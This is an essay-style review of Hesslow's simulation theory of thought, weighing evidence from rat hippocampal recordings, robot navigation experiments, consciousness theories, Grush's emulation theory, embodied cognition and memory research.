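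An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes even closer to Hesslow's explanation of the T-maze. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes how rats explored a straight track that was half dark and half bright, and later received two mild shocks on entering a shock zone. Afterwards they tended to stay in the light. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (2018) reports that when they stopped short of the zone, their hippocampal cells represented the path into it just before they turned round. Unlike Tolman and Gleitman's rats, these rats had received the shocks on the track itself, so ordinary punishment could explain why they stayed away. The recordings are therefore more informative than the avoidance itself.

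Other results fit Hesslow's account less well. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that cells in the rat hippocampus alternated between representing two upcoming paths about eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger near the decision point but did not seem to control directly which path the rats took. On Hesslow's account, the anticipated result should affect the choice.

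Hesslow also expects anticipation to accompany most actions. The regular alternation that Kay and colleagues found supports this, but *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) describes forward sweeps that appear early in learning and disappear as the choice becomes a habit.

The recordings are good evidence that rats' brains represent places they might go next, but weaker evidence for Hesslow's mechanism, in which a prepared movement activates sensory cortex. The recorded cells are in the hippocampus, not sensory cortex, and the recordings do not show that preparing to turn triggers the sweeps of activity. The results also fit the theory of cognitive maps, since a rat consulting a map might well look ahead along each path.

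### Evidence that action calls up perception

In 2012 Hesslow still acknowledged that there was "not much direct evidence" for anticipation. He pointed to the many nerve fibres that run from the frontal lobes to all parts of the sensory cortex, which provide the necessary connections, but their function was poorly understood. In monkeys, movement affects the activity of cells in an area that combines several senses.

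The behavioural experiments in his review are more persuasive. Turning an object by hand interfered with mental rotation in a way that suggested the simulated movement controlled the imagined rotation. People were better at judging how far they could tilt a glass of water before it spilled if they imagined tilting it themselves. Some patients who are unaware that one side of their body is paralysed apparently feel the paralysed arm move when they try to move it, so the attempt seems to be enough to produce the feeling.

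Hesslow also cites studies showing that when people recall a scene while looking at a blank screen, their eyes tend to move as if they were scanning the original. The eye movements might help to call up the image, but the image could equally be guiding the eyes. Hesslow says only that the results support his view "or at least are consistent with" it.

Hesslow's claim that preparing an action produces sensory activity seems to conflict with evidence that it suppresses such activity. The cortex responds less to sensations that people cause themselves, such as the sound of their own speech or the touch of their own fingers, which is why it is hard to tickle oneself. Hesslow replies that the simulated perception comes before the movement, while the suppression applies to the real sensation afterwards.

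That makes the findings compatible with Hesslow's account, but it is not evidence for the earlier activity. Even if the brain must predict a sensation to suppress it selectively, the prediction need not feel like anything or closely resemble the sensation. To support Hesslow, researchers would have to find activity in sensory cortex after a person prepares an action and before any result arrives, and show that it resembles the response to the real result.

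### The blindfolded robot

Hesslow offers a robot as proof that simple associations between actions and their results are enough for internal simulation. He writes that his collaborators Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Tom Ziemke had shown that the robot could navigate a simple environment "using only predicted stimuli as input".

The first, *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke, 2001), does not support this. The researchers used a computer simulation of a small two-wheeled robot called a Khepera, with a neural network controlling its wheels. The network learned to steer along corridors, and then also to predict the next readings of the robot's eight distance sensors. In the third experiment, the researchers cut off the sensors for ten time steps at a time and fed the network its own predictions instead.

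The robot usually failed to turn when it should have. Its sensors had a range of only about 55 millimetres, roughly the robot's width, and the network predicted poorly when an obstacle would appear in front. Jirenhed and colleagues concluded that the result counted neither for nor against the simulation hypothesis.

The second work was a technical report from 2002. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow published a later version of it as *Internal simulation of perception* (2005). They gave the simulated robot a sensor with a range of about 30 centimetres and put the robot in a loop of four corridors, with a rod visible at the end of each. One part of the new network converted sensor readings into wheel movements. A second part used the current readings and the movement to produce the next readings, much as s1 and r1 together produce s2 in Hesslow's scheme.

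This robot did much better. In one run, it completed a lap with its sensor on and then a second lap "blindfolded", making four well-timed turns over more than 100 time steps. Some runs lasted hundreds of steps, though many eventually ended in collisions. So the claim that a robot could navigate on self-generated input was true of the later work, at least in some runs and in a very simple world.

The self-generated readings, however, were quite unlike the real ones. Ziemke and colleagues found no version of the second part that produced similar readings. In the run they analysed, even the network units that controlled the turns were different. With its sensor on, the robot turned when it stopped detecting a rod. With the sensor off, the network had to track the number of steps since the last turn, and the self-generated readings served as a kind of counter.

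The training makes this less surprising. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best networks in each generation and varies them at random. In this experiment they no longer rewarded accurate prediction, but driving quickly and straight without hitting a wall. Each wheel's speed ran from 0 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards), and the score at each step was the sum of the two speeds minus the difference between them. Driving straight ahead at full speed earned 2 points, standing still earned 1 and spinning on the spot at full speed earned none. The networks did not have to learn to predict what the robot would have seen, as long as their output kept it on course.

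Ziemke and colleagues asked whether this counted as a simulation of perception. They noted that activity deeper in the network resembled real perception somewhat more than the input did, but were unsure whether to call it perception. Hesslow's stronger claim therefore does not follow. The robot did not acquire its predictions by associating actions with results, and these predictions hardly resembled perceptions. It also did not simulate action, since it was driving the whole time. Hesslow nevertheless cited both the 2001 and 2005 papers in his review as showing that anticipation enables robots to navigate.

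### From simulation to experience

Hesslow considers the theory's account of the inner world perhaps its most exciting feature. By "inner world" he means experience that does not depend directly on what is reaching the senses, such as a remembered tune or an imagined conversation. His argument is short, and one of its premises is unstated:

1. Simulated behaviour can produce activity in the sensory parts of the brain.
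2. This activity resembles the activity that the outside world produces in perception.
3. Activity that resembles perception in this way gives rise to an experience like that of perceiving.
4. A creature that simulates behaviour and perception will therefore experience an inner world.

Hesslow wrote in 2002 that simulation would "inevitably" bring the experience of an inner world. The first two premises are the simulation hypothesis itself, but "inevitably" depends on the third. The traces of imagined content in the visual cortex of people with aphantasia count against that premise, because they suggest that simulated perception can occur without the experience. Hesslow could reply that the traces are too weak or too altered to count as simulated perception. But if he explains how these people think by appealing to simulation they do not experience, he cannot also hold that simulation always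 brings experience.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, raised a related objection in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006). He accepted that the simulation hypothesis might explain the content of conscious thought, but argued that it does not explain what distinguishes conscious from unconscious activity in the brain.

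To remedy this, he combined it with Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. According to that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain and compete for access to a shared channel, the workspace. The winners' information is broadcast to all the others, which makes it conscious. Information that stays within a single process remains unconscious.

Shanahan built the combination into a controller of almost 40,000 artificial neurons for another simulated Khepera. In one run, the robot faced a green cylinder, with a red one to one side and a blue one to the other. It initially tended to turn right, but the controller held the movement back while it rehearsed the result. The workspace broadcast the image of the green cylinder, which called up an image of the red one, which the controller had associated with punishment. The tendency to turn right weakened, and the controller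 rehearsed a left turn, which called up an image of the blue cylinder and a reward. The robot then turned left. The process took about 17 seconds.

Shanahan compared the task to Tolman and Gleitman's maze, and his robot closely follows Hesslow's explanation of the rats' behaviour. The robot shows that the explanation can work, though Shanahan set up its associations with a training script rather than letting it discover them by exploring. He also admitted that it ignored many possible plans and could backtrack only crudely, which is the difficulty that the Tower of London task raises for Hesslow.

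If global workspace theory is right, the remedy answers the objection. It could also explain aphantasia, because activity in visual cortex might occur without reaching the workspace. But then a simulation is conscious because it is broadcast, and its resemblance to perception only determines what the experience is like, which gives simulation a smaller role than Hesslow wanted. Shanahan did not claim that his robot was conscious. He kept the word in quotation marks and pointed out how limited the robot's surroundings and behaviour were.

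Hesslow takes a different approach in his 2012 slides. When a person sees a ball, the sight prepares many responses at once, such as kicking it, catching it or saying "red", and one is selected. The abandoned responses also produce simulated perceptions, which the person can report afterwards: "I saw the ball and thought about kicking it." On this view, there is no moment at which brain activity turns conscious, and what needs explaining is why people later report that they were aware. This could answer Shanahan, but it would have to explain why people can report some simulated perceptions and not others.

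### Mental objects and Chalmers

In the 2012 review, Hesslow applies the theory to two older philosophical problems. One is what mental objects could be made of. An imagined tree has no weight and takes up no space, so it seems a strange kind of thing. Hesslow answers that it need not exist at all. A television viewer sees people who are not inside the set, because the screen produces patterns of light like those real people would produce. In the same way, the brain can produce the activity that a tree would cause, so a person can see a tree when there is no physical or mental tree. This is a good answer, and it would be just as good if some mechanism other than anticipation produced the activity.

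The other problem comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked in 1995, "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Hesslow treats this partly as a question about mechanism and offers simulation as an answer. He recognises that Chalmers means more than this, and says that neuroscience cannot yet address many problems of consciousness. Chalmers's "hard problem" applies as much to seeing a real tree as to imagining one. Hesslow explains how a brain that can already produce the experience of seeing a tree might also produce the experience of imagining one, but he leaves open why there is any experience in either case.

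His argument would apply to machines as well as people. In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) argued that there is an initial case that a robot that simulates perception has an inner world in the same sense as humans do. They thought that improvements requiring no new principle would make this idea intuitively reasonable.

In his slides, Hesslow raises the obvious objections: why this is more than a chain of causes, and why any other internal event in a machine would not count just as much. He then supposes that the robot could respond to the same simulated input in many ways, such as by describing the obstacle or drawing it. The blindfolded Khepera would have trouble doing this. It could use the readings it generated to time its turns, but they looked so little like the real ones that a drawing based on them would probably not show a rod.

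## Emulation theory, embodied cognition and the article's influence

Hesslow proposes that a prepared action calls up its likely result through learned associations. Researchers who study movement have proposed another mechanism, a working model of the body inside the brain. Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, built a general theory of imagery and perception on that idea. Grush (2004) argued in *The emulation theory of representation* that the brain contains emulators, circuits that mimic the body or its surroundings and predict what the senses are about to register.

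### How an emulator works

Signals from the eyes and limbs take time to reach the brain. Someone who relied on them alone during a fast movement would keep correcting errors that were already out of date. Engineers can avoid this problem by sending a copy of each command to a model of the machine, which predicts the feedback before it arrives. Grush thinks the brain does something similar, with the motor areas sending a command towards the muscles while a copy drives an emulator of the muscles and skeleton.

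No emulator is perfect, so the senses have to correct its predictions. Grush explains the correction with the Kalman filter, a method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements. For a single quantity, the rule is:

estimate = prediction + gain × (observation − prediction)

The gain is the fraction of the mismatch to correct. It depends on how reliable the prediction is compared with the observation. If P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the observation's error, the gain is P ÷ (P + R).

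Grush's example of a ship's navigator can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the navigator calculates from the last known position and the engine speed that the ship is 20 kilometres from port, while bearings on landmarks give a distance of 25. If the typical error is 1 kilometre for the prediction and 2 for the bearings, which were taken in haze, then P is 1, R is 4 and the gain is 0.2. The best estimate is 20 + 0.2 × 5, or 21 kilometres. If clear weather reduced the typical error of the bearings to half a kilometre, the gain would rise to 0.8 and the estimate to 24 kilometres. In both cases, the estimate becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

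In imagery, the gain is zero, so the observation has no effect and the estimate is just the prediction. A navigator can plan a voyage this way while the ship is still in port, moving a mark 20 kilometres along the chart for each imagined hour, as long as no orders reach the engine room. Similarly, during imagery the senses must not affect the brain's emulator, and something must suppress the motor command before it moves the body.

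Grush's main evidence for the correcting part comes from a 1995 experiment by Daniel Wolpert and colleagues. People moved a hand they could not see and then overestimated how far it had moved. The error grew for movements lasting up to about one second and shrank for longer ones. This makes sense if the brain relies on predictions at first and corrects them once feedback from the arm arrives. The experiment is good evidence about movement, but it does not show that people use the same emulator when they imagine moving.

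### A plan is not a sensation

Grush contrasts his view with what he calls the simulation theory, which he attributes to Marc Jeannerod and S. H. Johnson. He defines it as the view that motor imagery is only the motor areas running while disconnected from the body. He allows that perhaps nobody really holds this view.

Grush objects that a motor plan and an imagined movement are different kinds of thing. The plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas the imagined movement feels like a real arm bending. Something has to translate the plan into that feeling. In a real movement the body does this, because the plan moves the arm and receptors in the muscles and tendons register the result. Grush argues that only an emulator could do it in an imagined movement. He compares the emulator to a flight simulator, which turns a pilot's hand and foot movements into instrument readings and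 a view from the window. In this analogy, the theory he rejects implies that the pilot could get the same readings by making the movements without an aircraft or a simulator.

Mentally twisting a "b" and mentally twisting a "d" presumably require the same motor command but produce different visual images, so the command alone cannot explain the difference.

Grush also cites phantom limbs as evidence. Some people can move their phantom limb at will after an amputation, while others feel that it is paralysed. Those who feel paralysis had commonly lost the use of the limb some time before the amputation. Grush suggests that during this period the emulator adjusted to a limb that stayed still whatever the command, and that it continues to predict stillness. He thinks these people can still plan the movement, since they know what they cannot do. This is suggestive, but Grush learned of the pattern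 privately from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran and admits that it has exceptions. Knowing which movement one would like to make is also not obviously the same as preparing a motor command for it.

In a commentary published with Grush's article, Opher Donchin and Amir Raz replied that the argument assumes the brain plans movements in terms of joints or muscles. Experiments on how eye position affects reaching suggest that it may plan them in visual terms, which would give a plan and an image more in common. Donchin and Raz also pointed out that brain scans during motor imagery show activity in planning areas but no comparably convincing activity in the somatosensory cortex, which handles bodily sensation. In his published response, Grush leaves the question of location to neuroscientists and does not directly address the point about visual planning.

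Donchin and Raz weaken the argument about limbs more than the one about letters. The clockwise twist is the same for both letters, however the brain encodes it, so something else must produce the difference between the images. Donchin and Raz's point about the somatosensory cortex is also a problem for Hesslow, who would expect an imagined movement to produce a simulated feeling of moving. He cites a 1977 experiment in which people who imagined a touch on the arm showed increased activity in that part of the cortex, but this is evidence about imagined touch rather than imagined movement.

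### Whether the argument reaches Hesslow

Hesslow is not in the reference list that Grush shares with his commentators, so whether Grush's argument applies to him has to be inferred from what the two men wrote. It appears not to, because Hesslow thinks imagery requires more than preparing an action. Anticipation, his third assumption, turns the prepared action into a simulated perception, which is the translation Grush asks for. Because the current situation helps determine which perception follows, the same imagined twist can produce a rotated "b" on one occasion and a rotated "d" on another. Hesslow could also explain the paralysed phantom limbs. If trying to move an arm has for months led only to the feeling of a motionless arm, the attempt should call up that feeling.

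Hesslow's associations might count as an emulator by Grush's own standards. In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, Grush (2002) wrote that an emulator "might simply be a large associative memory implementing a lookup table". The table would contain past commands and their results, and a new command would retrieve the closest match. Grush repeated the point in 2004, although he assumed a more structured emulator there, whose separate parts represent variables such as the angle of the elbow and affect one another much as the real variables do.

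The choice between the two designs matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a lookup table can offer only the nearest past case but a structured model can work out the result of a new combination. Hesslow wants associations to handle novelty too, as when he imagines flying an aeroplane. Two systems built by Bartlett Mel in the 1980s suggest that associations can do this to some extent.

Grush describes two of Mel's systems. The first, a robot called Murphy, had a camera and an arm with three joints. While Murphy moved its arm, a grid of 64 by 64 units learned to associate the current picture and motor command with the next picture. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and camera and move an image of its arm around obstacles, backing up when a route failed. Once it found a working route, it reconnected the arm and carried out the movement in one go. The other system learned to rotate and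 enlarge images of wire-frame objects, including shapes it had not met in training.

Mel's Murphy is a better demonstration of anticipation than the blindfolded Khepera, whose self-generated readings hardly resembled real ones. Murphy learned from experience what its movements looked like and used the predicted images to plan. But its world was flat and very simple, and it needed a procedure for abandoning one route and trying another, which Hesslow's chain of associations lacks. It was Grush, not Mel, who interpreted Murphy as an emulator, and Hesslow could just as well have called it a simulation.

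### What still divides the two theories

Hesslow lists Grush among others with similar ideas, but distances himself from theories that appeal to representations or internal models. He compares talk of internal models to "dormitive virtues", an allusion to the doctor in Molière who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that someone expects to see milk because their brain contains a model of the fridge could be just as empty. Hesslow also thinks a theory is better if it needs only causes and effects.

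That is a fair complaint about vague uses of the term, but Grush specifies the parts of his model and how they interact. He also defines representation modestly, as something a system uses to stand in for something else. A chess player who tries out moves on a spare board is using it to represent the real game, whereas an orange sticker on the right button of an answering machine only draws attention to the button. By this definition Hesslow's simulated perceptions are representations, since they prompt the next action in place of real perceptions, so much of this disagreement is about the word "representation".

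Hesslow and Grush disagree more substantially about where simulation happens. Hesslow calls it essential to his argument that the brain simulates with the same mechanisms it normally uses to move and perceive, and not with a separate system such as the cerebellum. Grush describes specialised emulator circuits and cites evidence that the emulator of the muscles and skeleton is in the cerebellum. Catherine Reed and her co-authors objected that some cerebellar abnormalities do not seem to disrupt motor imagery. Grush admitted that this was a difficult point and replied that the damage had presumably missed the relevant regions. He and Hesslow differ much less on vision, where Grush expects the same areas to serve both seeing and imagining, as Murphy's grid did.

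Grush also allows for emulators that are not tied to any one sense. For example, a person can keep track of a silent object behind a screen although none of their senses detects it. Hesslow locates simulated perception in the sensory cortex and has no obvious counterpart to these emulators. They may make aphantasia easier for Grush to explain, because someone could imagine where things are without picturing them.

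The largest gap in Hesslow's account is sensory correction. He explains how an expected sight can replace a missing one, but gives no rule for what happens when a person expects milk and finds the fridge empty. Grush's gain provides such a rule. His theory also better explains patients who perceive badly but imagine well. When critics raised these cases, Grush answered that damage had cut off the signals from the senses but left the emulator and its motor input intact. The cases are harder to explain if, as Hesslow claims, imagining is essentially the same as perceiving.

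### Two meanings of "embodied"

People who call thought embodied disagree about how much of the body it requires. Some hold that a thinker must have a living body, or a body of a particular shape. Others mean that thinking reuses the brain areas that control and sense the body, so the body can stay idle while a person thinks.

Svensson and Ziemke (2004), in *Making Sense of Embodiment*, put Hesslow in the second camp, along with Grush, Jeannerod and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. They argued that higher thought is embodied because it partly reactivates the circuits of perception and action. Their reading is sympathetic, and Ziemke had worked with Hesslow on the Khepera robots. Svensson and Ziemke also used "simulation" and "emulation" more or less interchangeably, which obscures the disagreements about correction and separate circuits.

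Their classification is nevertheless right. Hesslow's theory allows a person paralysed by curare to go on thinking, and he is willing to credit a robot with an inner world, which would make no sense if thought required living tissue. The body matters mainly for learning, because people find out what their actions lead to by performing them. Hesslow does share the distrust of representations found among more radical supporters of embodiment. O'Shea and Moran argue in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* that Jeannerod's theory appears incompatible with embodied cognition because it treats motor imagery as the representational stage of an action. Hesslow's version avoids that particular conflict because it does not rely on representations.

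Caramazza, Anzellotti and colleagues (2014), in *Embodied Cognition and Mirror Neurons*, argued against reuse, focusing mainly on how people know what words and objects mean. In one study they discuss, telling colours apart and remembering the colour of a taxi activated an overlapping area on the underside of the brain. They argued that one area contains several populations of neurons, so the two tasks may not share a mechanism. Brain damage can also destroy either ability and spare the other. Theories that treat concepts as abstract symbols predict some overlap too.

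Their other objection is that activity in the motor cortex may be a consequence of understanding an action word, even though it can begin within 200 milliseconds of reading the word. In one experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area of the left temporal lobe that handles the meaning of action verbs. The motor cortex then stopped responding differently to action verbs and other verbs. Caramazza and colleagues concluded that the processing of meaning elsewhere in the brain drives the motor activity.

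Hesslow could reply that his central example is a person trying out a course of action, not one reading a verb. Someone might understand "kick" without using the motor areas and still need them to work out whether a kick would send the ball over a fence. The evidence for this kind of thought also goes beyond overlap. Mark Wexler and colleagues found that turning something by hand interferes with mental rotation, and Grush adds that people did much better when the manual and mental rotations were in the same direction.

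Valérie Gaveau and her co-authors suggested that this result might arise because the imagined rotation clashed with what the real twist led the brain to expect to see, rather than with the motor command itself. Grush found this implausible, because people do not seem to picture rotated letters whenever they turn a wrist. Hesslow could accept either explanation, since the alternative also assumes that a motor command calls up its visual result.

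Even so, interference does not prove that the motor areas are necessary for rotating an image. The critics' objections are also stronger against Hesslow's 2002 claim than against his later one. The 2002 claim was about thinking in general, which presumably includes understanding a sentence, while the later claim was about some important kinds of thinking.

### What others took from the article

Researchers have used the article's theory to build robots and neural networks. Hesslow and several colleagues in Lund developed a network called the Associative Self-Organizing Map, which he cites as capturing the idea that linked predictions can serve as a cognitive map. Since he helped design the network, it is a development of his theory and not an independent test. Shanahan's robot controller is better evidence that researchers outside Hesslow's circle found the theory useful.

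Motor imagery supplied much of the evidence for Hesslow's first assumption, but O'Shea and Moran wrote in 2017 that his account had not yet been directly related to the processes behind motor imagery. They thought it could broadly explain the experience of imagining a movement. They took their detailed claims from Jeannerod and cited Hesslow for a different meaning of "simulation", one based on association and anticipation without internal models.

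### From imagination to memory

In his 2012 restatement, Hesslow extended the theory to memory, arguing that there is no clear line between imagining and remembering. Someone who imagines walking around a familiar city is also remembering it, and someone who imagines a new place builds it from remembered pieces. Imagining and remembering are both simulated perception, and they differ mainly in the behaviour that evokes it.

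Hesslow predicts from this that the frontal lobes should help to call up memories and that remembering should resemble imagining in the brain. He reports strong evidence for both. Patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, for example, are much worse than other people at imagining new experiences. The studies of eye movements during recall also found that people whose eyes retraced their original path more closely remembered the scene more accurately.

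These results fit the theory, but they support it less strongly than the word "predictions" suggests, because researchers had already published them when Hesslow offered his explanation. The amnesic patients also raise the question of what the hippocampus contributes to simulation, which Hesslow does not answer. He describes only a chain running between the frontal lobes and the sensory cortex.

Hesslow makes a bolder claim about working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. In a standard test, a monkey watches an experimenter put food in one of two wells and cover both with identical cards. A screen then hides the wells for several seconds before the monkey chooses one. The usual explanation is that circuits in the prefrontal cortex store the location in a temporary buffer. Hesslow proposes that the monkey keeps preparing to lift the correct card and, while it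 does, "sees" the food underneath. This would explain why such tasks involve both prefrontal and sensory cortex, without assuming a special storage device.

This explanation relies almost entirely on the prepared action. A monkey that kept preparing to lift the left-hand card would choose correctly whether or not it also simulated the sight of the food. A harder test for Hesslow would be a task in which the animal has to remember a colour before it knows which movement it will have to make, because it could not then hold the answer as a prepared reach. Hesslow would have to find some other action that the animal could sustain during the delay, such as looking for the colour, and show that this action keeps the colour in mind.
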